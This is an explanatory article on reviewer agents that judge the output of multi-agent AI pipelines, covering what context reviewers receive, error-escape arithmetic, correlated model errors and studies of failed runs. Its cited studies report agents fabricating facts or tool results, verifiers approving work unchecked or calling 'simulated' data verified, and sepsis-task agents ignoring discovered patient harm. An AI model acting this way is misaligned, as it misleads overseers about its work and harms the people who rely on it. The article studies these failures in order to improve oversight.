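# AI reviewer agents that judge finished work without seeing how it was produced

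## What reviewer agents are and what they are shown

A language-model agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter and reading the results. A multi-agent pipeline divides a job among several agents. One might plan, another gather material and another write, each passing its output to the next as text or files. Many pipelines end with a reviewer, an agent whose only job is to judge what the others made. Builders also call it a verifier, critic, checker, judge or grader. The producer is the agent, or chain of agents, whose work the reviewer judges.

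Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the simplest arrangement and calls it "among the most deployed". A generator makes a first attempt, and a verifier accepts it or rejects it with feedback. The generator then tries again until the verifier accepts or the attempts run out.

One reason to add a reviewer agent is that there is more code to review than people can read. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) a day by October 2025. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies of code repositories which found that most pull requests written by agents get no review, and that those that do are often reviewed only by other agents.

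The other reason is that models judge their own work too leniently. In March 2026 Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described a system that builds web applications over several hours. Its agents confidently praised their own work when a person would have called it mediocre. Using a separate agent as the judge did not fix this, since it was also a language model and tended to be generous too. But it was far easier to tune a separate evaluator to be sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

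### Forms of reviewer

The simplest reviewer is a model prompted to give a verdict. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing under review, C is whatever else the judge receives, such as a rubric or a reference answer, and ŷ is the verdict. Anything outside x and C can affect the verdict only through what the model knows from training.

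A critic sends its comments back to the producer, which then revises the work, and these comments matter at least as much as the verdict. A gatekeeper decides whether the work goes out. In the Anthropic application builder, for example, a score below the threshold on any grading criterion failed that whole stage of the build. A separate program can also make this decision using the reviewer's findings. Anthropic's commercial service *Code Review* doesn't approve or block changes itself, but a team can write a script that blocks a merge based on the number of serious findings.

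The last form gathers its own evidence. You et al. call it Agent-as-a-Judge and describe it as a loop in which the judge picks a check based on the evidence so far, runs it, and adds the result to that evidence. The judge gives a verdict when the checking ends. A check might open a file, run some code or look up a document. Several copies of a model voting on the same packet do not qualify, because none of them gathers new evidence.

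One reviewer can be several of these at once, and many are.

### An invented pipeline

The following pipeline and its figures are invented. A client wants a short report on the market for heat pumps in one country. A researcher agent collects figures from the web, a writer agent turns them into a report, and a reviewer agent reads the report and approves it. The report includes the sentence "Sales to homes and offices reached €310 million in 2025."

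The report is the **artifact**. A reviewer could tell from the report alone if its regional shares added up to 108 percent. The sentence about €310 million has no such flaw, and it is clear, plausible and has a footnote.

The **sources** are the documents the report must be faithful to, in this case a trade association's bulletin. The bulletin gives €310 million as a forecast for 2026, and someone would have to check the bulletin to see the mistake.

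The **requirements** are the client's brief, which asked for homes only. A reviewer who saw the bulletin but not the brief would accept "homes and offices", because the bulletin counts both.

The **production record**, also called a trajectory or trace, is the log of what the agents read, ran, tried and discarded, and of the reasoning they wrote. Here, the researcher agent opens a table from the national statistics office that puts 2025 sales at €240 million, notes that the two totals disagree, and drops this lower one. The writer never received the table and the report does not cite it, so a reviewer would not find it through the bulletin or the brief.

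The production context consists of the sources, the requirements and the production record. A blind reviewer lacks the sources or requirements that the artifact had to respect, and an informed reviewer is the same reviewer with that material added. Studies define "blind" differently, so some blind reviewers see the user's question and others see only the answer. A reviewer in a fresh session, meaning a new conversation that carries nothing over from the producer's, is not necessarily blind, because it can still receive every source.

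*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) examines a real exchange in which a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not settle the cost. A judge shown only that answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs, which is understandable, since a careful system should decline to guess when the information is missing. But one of the passages gave a price range per square foot, and the same judge flagged the answer once it had the passages.

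### What reviewers receive in practice

According to Kumar and colleagues, a general-purpose judge for question answering usually gets the user's question and the system's reply, and in some set-ups a scoring rubric or reference answer as well. Checks for summaries also include the source document, and checks for answers drawn from retrieved passages include those passages. Standard templates have no field for the system prompt and policy that the producer had to follow, or for the tools it called. If the heat-pump client's "homes only" rule were in a system prompt, a reviewer built on such a template would not see it.

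Pipelines that answer questions with teams of agents vary more in what they show the reviewer. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) documents a run in which a solver agent was told to send the verifier its answer and its reasoning. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a search agent's supervisor gets the question and the agent's full action history, and uses them to decide whether to accept a submitted answer. If it rejects the answer, the agent redoes the work using the supervisor's feedback.

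The real system most similar to the heat-pump pipeline is a demonstration by Nowicki and Bhat (2026) in *Outcomes*, a guide to Anthropic's agent platform. A writer agent drafts a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars, with a word-for-word quotation from each source. The grader starts with an empty context and gets the brief and a rubric, but none of the writer's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, this separation is meant to keep the producer's choices from influencing the grader.

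Still, this grader has the writer's tools, and the rubric requires it to fetch every cited page, search for the quoted words and judge whether they support the claim. In the published run, the first draft failed two of seven coverage items. The second draft failed because it cited a press release filed with the US securities regulator for a charging company's loss, when the rubric required an annual or quarterly report. The third draft passed. This is a single run published by the vendor, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it works.

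*Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026), by contrast, gives its verifier the planning agent's intermediate thoughts, tool calls and tool responses as well as the final plan. A fixed rule also requires every web address in the report to match one that the system retrieved and opened. Checking this requires the production log, because the report alone doesn't show whether the agent read a page or only named it.

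In coding, the minimum packet is the diff, the list of lines that a change adds and removes. Most earlier attempts at automated review supplied the diff and perhaps a little surrounding code, as Trębacz and colleagues recount, which is fast but hides how the change interacts with the rest of the program. Current products give more:

- OpenAI's reviewer can search the whole repository and run code.
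- Anthropic's service reads the diff against the full codebase, plus rules that the team has written down for the project.
- JetBrains' *Code review agent* can open and search project files but never runs builds or tests.
- The evaluator in the Anthropic application builder clicks through the running program as a user would, working down a list of criteria agreed beforehand (27 of them for one level editor).

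Reviewers usually don't see the record of how the work was produced. Estes and colleagues point out that conventional review of an agent's pull request shows the diff and the agent's description of it, but not what the agent inspected or which attempts failed.

Reviewer agents in automated research are shown the least. The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them, includes an Automated Reviewer. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), Yamada, Lange and colleagues give this reviewer the PDF of the manuscript and a conference's reviewing guidelines, but not the code or raw results. It writes five reviews, and another model call, acting as area chair, merges them into a decision. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that a reviewer of this kind would have no way to know if every ablation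 study (an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed) were fabricated.

Reviewer agents can also be shown the code behind a paper. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of papers from the Nature family of journals, AI reviewers opened the submitted code and found bugs that the manuscripts did not reveal. Code inspection accounted for 28 of the 132 comments on the AI reviewers' strengths. Reviewers can only check such material if it exists, and often it isn't released. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 runnable research systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

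### Measuring a reviewer

A reviewer can miss an error, or it can flag something correct as an error, which is a false positive. Suppose the hypothetical pipeline produces 100 reports, 20 with a serious error and 80 sound, and three different reviewers judge them all.

| Reviewer | Faulty, flagged | Faulty, passed | Sound, flagged | Sound, passed | Recall | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
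| Selective | 14 | 6 | 8 | 72 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Flags everything | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0.00 | none | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Recall is the share of real errors that a reviewer finds, which is 14 of 20 for the selective reviewer. Precision is the share of its complaints that are right, here 14 of 22. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low if either is low. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items flagged (0.70) and the share of sound items left alone (72 of 80, or 0.90). Random guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

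The reviewer that flags everything has perfect recall but no value, because someone still has to check all 100 reports. Balanced accuracy gives it the same score as the reviewer that approves everything. F1 is less dependable here, because if 80 of the 100 reports were faulty, flagging all 100 would earn an F1 of 0.89 without any judgement. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the F1 formula, which ignores sound items correctly left unflagged.

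An imperfect reviewer also makes the difference in fault rates between producers look smaller than it is. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items flagged. The selective reviewer flags 70% of faulty items and 10% of sound ones, a difference of 0.60, so a true gap of 20 percentage points between two writer agents would appear as 12.

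Published scores need careful interpretation. Yamada and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 0.69 for their Automated Reviewer on papers from 2017 to 2024, against 0.66 for human reviewers in a separate experiment. A rule that rejected every paper had an ordinary accuracy of 0.65, because most of the papers were rejections, but a balanced accuracy of 0.50. "Positive" means "accept" in their table, so a false positive is a weak paper that was accepted. The score of 0.69 measures agreement with the conference's decisions, which were made by human committees, and doesn't show whether the reviewer would notice an invented experiment.

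How to trade recall against precision depends on who bears the consequences of mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues want a comment only where the probability that it is right, times what it would save, outweighs the effort of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. They gave up some recall because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. Nowicki and Bhat lean towards strictness because an over-strict grader adds one more loop, while a lenient one lets the bad version stand. That reasoning holds as long as the producer does not damage sound work when responding to a false complaint.

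### Four views

There are four views on what a reviewer agent should work from. The first is that it should see only the finished work, in a fresh session, so that the producer's reasoning can't sway it. The second is that it should also see the sources and requirements, because many errors are simply mismatches between the work and these documents. The third is that it should see the production record as well, which contains discarded evidence and failed attempts. The fourth is that it should trust reading less and rely on test results. These views differ on whether the important errors are visible in the finished work, whether the producer's account informs or misleads a reviewer, how much material a reviewer can use before more becomes a hindrance, and how much of the work tests can verify.

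## How errors get past every reviewer in a pipeline

One misreading near the start of a pipeline can put a false claim in the finished work, even if every later agent does its job properly. In the heat-pump example it could happen like this:

1. The researcher agent opens the trade association's bulletin, which forecasts sales of €310 million for 2026. It writes "2025 sales: €310 million" in its notes, with a link to the bulletin.
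2. The writer agent gets the notes but not the bulletin. It copies the figure correctly and turns the link into a footnote.
3. The reviewer agent gets the report. The figure agrees with the rest of the text and the footnote looks in order, so the reviewer approves it.

The writer relied on the notes, and the reviewer checked the report against itself. Nobody compared the report with the bulletin.

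Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this process to a game of telephone. They examined three open-source systems that search the web and write cited reports. To find which agent introduced a mistake, they checked sampled sentences from each agent against only what that agent had received. They counted unsupported claims and missing or incomplete citations as mistakes. Agents that condensed a single document made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences, while the researcher agents, which combine material from many documents into notes, made mistakes in 47% to 71%.

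Many of those mistakes never reach the final report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 85% of the errors in final reports came from the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported claims, which a reviewer could catch by comparing the report with the orchestrator's inputs, without going back to the web pages. To catch an error that the researcher introduced, like the one about heat pumps, the reviewer would need the source itself. A model did the grading in this study, and its grades matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences.

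### The arithmetic of escape

Call an error visible if something in the material that reviewers receive would reveal it. Suppose a share v of all errors is visible, and each of n reviewers catches a share c of the visible ones, independently of the others. The reviewers catch none of the invisible errors. A visible error escapes only if all n reviewers miss it, which has probability (1 − c)^n. The total share that escapes is therefore:

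(1 − v) + v(1 − c)^n

If 40 of 100 errors are visible to reviewers (v = 0.4) and each reviewer catches 60% of the visible errors that reach it (c = 0.6), one reviewer misses 16 visible errors and all 60 invisible ones, so 76 get through. A second reviewer catches 60% of those 16 and leaves about 6, which brings the total down to about 66.

| Reviewers | Errors escaping, v = 0.4 | Errors escaping, v = 0.8 |
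|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 52 |
| 2 | 66 | 33 |
| 3 | 63 | 25 |
| 5 | 60 | 21 |
| Unlimited | 60 | 20 |

One reviewer that can see 80% of the errors does better than any number of reviewers that can see 40%. Improving the reviewer has the same limit. With v = 0.4, even a reviewer that catches every visible error (c = 1) misses 60 of every 100 errors. A stronger model or a stricter prompt can raise c, but only different material can raise v. Better material also helps more when there are more reviewers, because each additional visible error has a 60% chance of being caught with one reviewer and an 84% chance with two.

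The values of v and c here are invented. The formula also holds c fixed as v rises, although a reviewer with more to read may catch a smaller share of the errors in it. And it assumes that reviewers miss errors independently, despite a lot of evidence that they don't.

### Why a second reviewer adds less than it should

If two reviewers find the same errors hard, the second will tend to miss what the first missed. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two checkers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, where ρ is the correlation between their misses:

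P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In the example, both miss rates are 0.4, so the first term is 0.16 and the square root is 0.24. The two reviewers both miss 6.4 of the 40 visible errors when ρ = 0 and 9.9 when ρ = 0.36. The second reviewer therefore catches nearly 10 of the 16 errors that the first missed when the two are independent (ρ = 0), about 6 when ρ = 0.36, and none when ρ = 1.

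Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation of 0.36 in pairs of models from the same family judging true and false statements. They read the verdicts from the models' internal activations, using simple classifiers called probes. For pairs from different families, the correlation fell to 0.26. In the example, picking a reviewer from another developer would stop only one more error in 100. The effect in the study's results was similarly small: same-family pairs both accepted a false statement 9.8% of the time, against 8.9% for mixed pairs, and with another kind of probe the mixed pairs did slightly worse. The second reviewer's accuracy can matter more than its family. If its miss rate were 0.2 instead of 0.4, with ρ still at 0.36, both reviewers would miss only 6 of the 40.

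Accurate models also tend to make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at 71 models answering multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and, even after controlling for company, between more accurate models. This affects judging too, because a model that marks another's answers against its own passes any wrong answer they share.

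Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth. For k judges with average error correlation φ, the estimate is k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ). With nine judges and φ = 0.391, that comes to 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the estimate to 1.9 votes.

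Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and some of the items divided those people too. Kohli also cautions that the result may differ for code review. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) provides a little evidence on that. Five models reviewed 150 code samples, and none of them found anything in 19 of the samples.

Pairwise correlations can understate how often all models fail on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models 330 open-ended maths problems, and every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. The pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. No method of voting or choosing among the models' answers can get such a problem right. These models were solving problems, not reviewing solutions, and 17 is a small count, but if reviewers behave similarly, some visible errors will get through no matter how many reviewers check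 the work.

A different model can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that produced the work found 42.7% of them. One review by that model plus one by a model from another developer found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The records for the same-model reviews also lack the raw output, and Song excluded one run whose origin was uncertain.

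*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares adding agents with adding information fairly directly, though its agents debated rather than reviewed. The study ran 7,300 tasks with teams of open-weight models and examined 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Letting the agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require facts from several sources. Some of that gain must come from better first answers rather than better checking. But agents also made mistakes in 91% of a sample of 500 successful debates, and the failed debates differed mainly in that no agent corrected the mistakes.

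### What verification looks like in failed runs

In the cases described so far, errors escaped because the reviewers lacked the evidence or all missed the same thing. In logs of real runs, the check that would have found the error often never took place.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and poor verification. Six experts read 150 traces (logs of runs) from five multi-agent frameworks without fixing the categories in advance, each spending more than 20 hours. Three annotators then labelled small batches independently and revised the definitions until they agreed closely (Cohen's kappa 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). OpenAI's o1 model, which had a kappa of 0.77 with the experts, applied the labels to 1,642 traces from seven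 frameworks.

In the latest version of the paper, missing or incomplete verification makes up 8.2% of failures, incorrect verification 9.1%, and stopping too early, which belongs to the same group, 6.2%. The 14 percentages sum to about 100, so they are shares of all the failures found, not of runs. They also don't measure how often reviewers let errors through. If an agent ignores an instruction and the faulty result goes out, the failure may be counted only under "disobeys the task specification" (11.8%), even though any reviewer at the end of the run let it pass.

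The best-known case is a chess program written by ChatDev, a framework in which agents play the roles in a software company. The program went through ChatDev's review phases and compiled, but it had bugs when it ran, and no agent had checked it against the rules of chess. Cemri and colleagues found that many verifiers made only superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled or still had TODO comments, even when their prompts asked for thorough verification. Adding a step that checked ChatDev's programs against the task's high-level objective improved its success rate by 15.6%. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current ones, so this figure may be out of date.

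Newer verifiers still skip checks. *TeamBench* (2026) examines 384 cases in which a verifier agent accepted faulty work. Some verifiers approved the work without inspecting the evidence from the agent that did it. Others repeated that agent's claim to have finished, without checking the work against the requirements. A few started editing the code themselves instead of judging it.

### Ninety-five failed runs

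*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how errors survive. It analyzes 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, drawn from two public collections. For each run, a separate instance of Claude read the whole log and recorded where the fault began, how it spread, whether anything contradicted it, and what could have stopped it.

Faults entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run in the larger collection, and typically became apparent only near the end. (Coding agents also often build on a mistake they haven't noticed.) In 42% of runs, the fault was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact or the result of a lookup it never performed.

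In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the failure. Agents acted on it in only 7 of those runs. In 60 of the 68 (88%), the evidence was available to an agent but had no effect. No agent mentioned it in 41 of these runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on regardless. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

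Noticing a problem did not lead to a repair either. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and some response followed in 34 runs, usually a new plan or another attempt, but no response fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, and the same problem came back in another form.

Incorrect verification occurred in 44 runs, with five kinds of origin:

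- wrong decisions (16 runs)
- fabrications (16)
- handoffs that garbled the task (6)
- misread observations (4)
- defective briefs (2)

A verifier needs different information to catch errors with different origins. To catch a fabricated fact, it needs the fact's source. To catch an error caused by a garbled handoff, it needs the user's original request, because the answer may correctly answer the wrong question. A general instruction to check more carefully provides neither the source nor the request.

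The annotator also judged which controls could have addressed each error. An independent judge that read the evidence the agents had left unused could have addressed the error in 70 of the 95 runs (74%), the most of any control. Setting the task's scope and acceptance criteria at the start could have done so in 67% of runs, checking beliefs against the environment in 43%, and tests in 21%. Unlike a reviewer that sees only the final answer, this judge needs the record of how the work was produced, as audits that use logs do.

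The 74% is a rough upper limit on what such a judge might achieve. Nobody reran the systems with any of these controls in place. Agents in at least 60 of these runs already had the contradicting evidence and failed to use it, and a judge could also fail to use it. The annotations come from a model, Claude, and the only human check on them is a comparison with existing labels. In 88 runs where people had marked the decisive mistake, Claude placed the origin within one step of it 59% of the time. The runs also cover only question answering and programming in sandboxes, and Wang and colleagues did not select them at random.

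One finding doesn't depend on the annotator. A plain text search of one group of 58 runs showed that the model provider's content filter had stopped the lead agent in 26. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. An agent that reviewed the work before the software printed that answer would not have seen it.

### When the whole result is nobody's job

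Agents may leave evidence unused because acting on it is not part of their assignment. In psychology, diffusion of responsibility is people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also act. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for this tendency in teams of Claude models.

In the main experiment, agents built a program that decides whether to treat or discharge hospital patients who may have sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals on the data provided, so the agents had to choose a balance between them. Either one agent did the whole job, or a project manager split it into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points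 below that of the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models.

Adding reviewers did not reliably close this gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried a dedicated reviewer for every coder, coders reviewing each other, and the manager reviewing everyone. They also tried each setup with reviewers instructed to test the whole system's behaviour and ask for changes if it was unsafe. These reviewers had far more information than a blind reviewer has, yet their teams still tended to do worse than a single agent with no reviewer.

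One apparent reason in the logs is that a coder responsible for one part might never run the complete program on patient data, and so never learn that it was sending people with sepsis home. Mythos Preview teams ran such tests and discovered harm less often than single agents did. When they did discover harm, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some agents said another agent should fix the problem, and others argued that it didn't need fixing.

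Making one agent responsible for the whole program helped. The manager named one of the eight coders as safety lead, who had to ensure that the combined program met the safety goal and had the authority to change any file. Averaged over five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 26 percentage points higher than with the ordinary team, about the same gain as from using a single agent (24 points). Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not work reliably. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification for the team worked best, raising the share by 32 points.

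About three quarters of the safety lead's benefit disappears once the analysis accounts for whether anyone tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. That fits diffusion of responsibility, but the experimenters did not control these behaviours directly, so the analysis can't prove that the behaviours caused the improvement. The safety specification barely changed how often agents tested or found problems, and probably made their individual decisions more cautious instead.

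The effect was much weaker in a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. A safety lead alone improved the safety score by 1.5 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect, while the lead and the specification together improved it by 8.5. Differences in testing and fixing explained little of the gap between teams and single agents. All the teams used Claude models, so it is unclear how far the result extends to other developers' models.

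## The case for a reviewer that sees only the finished work

In many of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent continued to treat an error as true after encountering evidence against it. A reviewer that reads the producer's whole conversation can pick up the same error. In the first of the four views, the reviewer therefore gets only the finished work, in a fresh session.

Suppose the writer agent in the heat-pump pipeline reviews its own report. Its conversation contains the researcher's notes, so it starts from the belief that sales were €310 million in 2025. It also knows what every vague phrase means. If the report mentions an "adjusted total" without explaining the adjustment, the agent can easily miss the omission because the explanation is in its conversation. The client will have only the report. A reviewer in a fresh session is in much the same position, so it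 is more likely to ask what the adjustment was.

Long conversations also make models less reliable. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, warns that performance falls as the context window fills with messages, files and command output, and that the agent may forget earlier instructions. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) puts a typical production session at more than 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) and a review of the finished work alone at about 5,000. A fresh review can therefore be cheaper than another turn in the old conversation.

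Journals, publishers and software teams have long asked people who did not make a piece of work to check it. Song's explanation is that authors know the intent behind an ambiguous line of code and the reasoning behind an odd claim, so neither looks wrong to them. A reviewer without that knowledge has to judge what is on the page, and the producer's explanation cannot sway it. In a pilot that Song describes in a later paper, agents that could see earlier agents' conclusions simply confirmed them.

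### Who recommends it

Anthropic's Claude Code documentation suggests having one session write the code and another review it, because in a fresh context Claude "won't be biased toward code it just wrote". The reviewer can be a subagent, which has its own context window and gets the diff and any criteria the user supplies, but not the reasoning behind the change. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends such a check before committing code, to catch problems that familiarity might hide. Course slides from UT Austin similarly describe agreement as "the easy continuation" for a builder that reviews its own change, because its earlier choices are still in context.

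OpenAI's *Best practices*, a guide to its Codex agent, gives this approach less support. It describes a review command and warns that using one thread for a whole project leads to bloated context. But it advises users to stay in the same thread while working on the same problem, because this preserves the reasoning trail.

None of these guides recommends hiding the requirements. Anthropic's documentation describes how to have the reviewer compare the diff with the original plan. It also warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and suggests limiting the reviewer to gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements. Song's protocol is stricter because it withholds the request as well as the conversation.

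The comparison with the client supports only the milder version. The heat-pump client has never seen the writer's reasoning but knows that the brief said "homes only". A reviewer without the brief would not know about that restriction, so could not recognize the mistake.

### The self-correction blind spot

Early research on self-correction gave builders a reason to distrust self-review. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2024) found that models could not reliably fix their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying sometimes made their answers worse. The finding left open whether the models lacked the knowledge to recognise an error or had it and did not use it.

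*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates the two explanations by presenting the same error in two places. In one version, Tsui writes the error into the model's own unfinished response and lets the model continue. In the other, the error is in the user's message and the model replies to it. For example, a model that finds "the answer is 3" in its own response to "what is 1 + 1?" may stop there. When a user writes the same thing, the model points out that the answer is 2. A model that corrects the user has the knowledge it needs to correct the error in its own response.

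Tsui defines the blind spot as:

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's own text) ÷ (accuracy when the error is in the user's message)

If a model recovers the right answer 80% of the time when the error is a user's, and 28% of the time when the error is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open-source models without reasoning training, on problems ranging from trivial sums to multi-step maths. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

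The likely cause is training data. Most examples used to teach models to follow instructions are polished answers, and in several widely used datasets the median example has no words like "wait" or "but" that might introduce a correction. When Tsui added "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. Training one small model on 5,306 examples with many corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. In two small models, Tsui also increased self-correction by shifting their internal activations towards the pattern they show when the text comes from a user.

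A fresh session should help for the same reason, since the model reads the artifact as someone else's text. Tsui suggests that systems with several agents may partly avoid the blind spot this way. But the 64.5% is a poor guide to how much a builder would gain. Models trained to reason step by step had a small or even negative blind spot, and most leading models are now trained this way. The test also measures whether a model interrupts itself unprompted. The word "Wait" was enough to remove most of the effect, and asking a producer to review its work is a much stronger cue.

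The errors in the main test were also planted. Tsui separately tested mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these mistakes were presented as coming from an outside source, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. That is better than catching none, but the models still missed about nine in ten.

### The Cross-Context Review experiment

Song tested how a fresh session affects review itself, using the 30 artifacts and 150 planted errors that the later two-model study reused. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the artifacts in Korean and planted five errors in each: a factual mistake, a contradiction, a poor fit with the intended environment, something the audience could misread, and an omission. One error made a business-day calculator count Saturdays, and another credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic created.

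The same model then reviewed each artifact under four conditions, three times per condition, for 360 reviews in total. In the first condition, the model reviewed its work in the session that had produced it. In the second, it reviewed the work again in that session, with its first review still visible. In the third and fourth, it worked in a fresh session, given the original request and the artifact in the third and only the artifact in the fourth. A program compared the location and wording of each complaint with the planted errors to decide which complaints were right.

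| Review condition | F1, run 1 | F1, run 2 | F1, run 3 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, artifact only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 25.7% | 28.6% | excluded | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, request and artifact | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% |

The artifact-only reviewer has the best average, but it came first only in run 1. The first version of the paper tested only that run and reported a significant advantage over all three alternatives. The corrected second version averages the runs, and only the advantage over a second same-session review remains significant (p = 0.004, where the conventional threshold is below 0.05). The advantage over the reviewer that also had the request narrowly misses that threshold (p = 0.057), and the advantage over a single same-session review is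 far from significant (p = 0.26).

Song excluded the third same-session run because 92% of its complaints appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, and so may not be unedited model output. That run had an F1 of only 19.4%, and including it would make all three comparisons significant. Song describes the remaining runs as unverified rather than clean.

Precision fell from 26.2% in the first same-session review to 21.0% in the second, so reviewing again in the same conversation mostly added noise. A builder who wants a second review should probably get it from a fresh session, but the experiment does not establish that a fresh session works better than a single review by the producer.

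Language also complicates the surviving comparison, because the fresh sessions wrote their reviews in English and the same-session reviews were in Korean. English may suit the model better, but the matching program looked for keywords from Korean descriptions, so it may have scored the English reviews too low.

The results offer tentative support for hiding the request. Among the fresh sessions, the reviewer without it scored nearly five points higher. In the later study, withholding the request raised F1 by 3.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though GPT-5.4 scored 0.2 points lower. Song hypothesizes that a reviewer with a list of requirements may check the list and overlook everything else. But Song did not test the later study's differences for significance, and the gain for Flash falls to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing.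 None of the five kinds of planted error was specifically a breach of the request, so reviewers had little opportunity to benefit from knowing it.

Every condition did badly at finding errors of fit with the intended environment. The single same-session review found 18% of them, the artifact-only review 13%, and the fresh review with the request 9%. A blind reviewer can't tell that code is wrong for its environment if nothing in the code reveals the environment, but missing information can't fully explain the results, because reviewers with the whole conversation did little better.

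### Three meanings of independence

People who recommend a fresh session often call the result an independent review. Engineers have used the word "independent" for longer. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, trace its use through standards for critical software, which require people other than the developers to verify the product. One of these standards, IEEE 1012, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence.

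Sion and April adapt all three kinds of independence to agents. For technical independence, the verifier must not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or artifacts, and it may be a different model. Managerial independence means that the builder's control loop doesn't start, configure or stop the verifier. They replace financial independence with independent incentives, because a verifier rewarded whenever the pipeline succeeds has the same reason to approve as the builder.

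A reviewer can be technically independent by working in a separate session, being a different model, or relying on separate evidence, and it can have any one of these without the others. In the heat-pump pipeline, a new session would keep the reviewer from seeing the writer's conversation. A different model might also notice things that the writer's model tends to miss. But the reviewer would need separate evidence, in this case the trade association's bulletin, to learn that the €310 million was a forecast.

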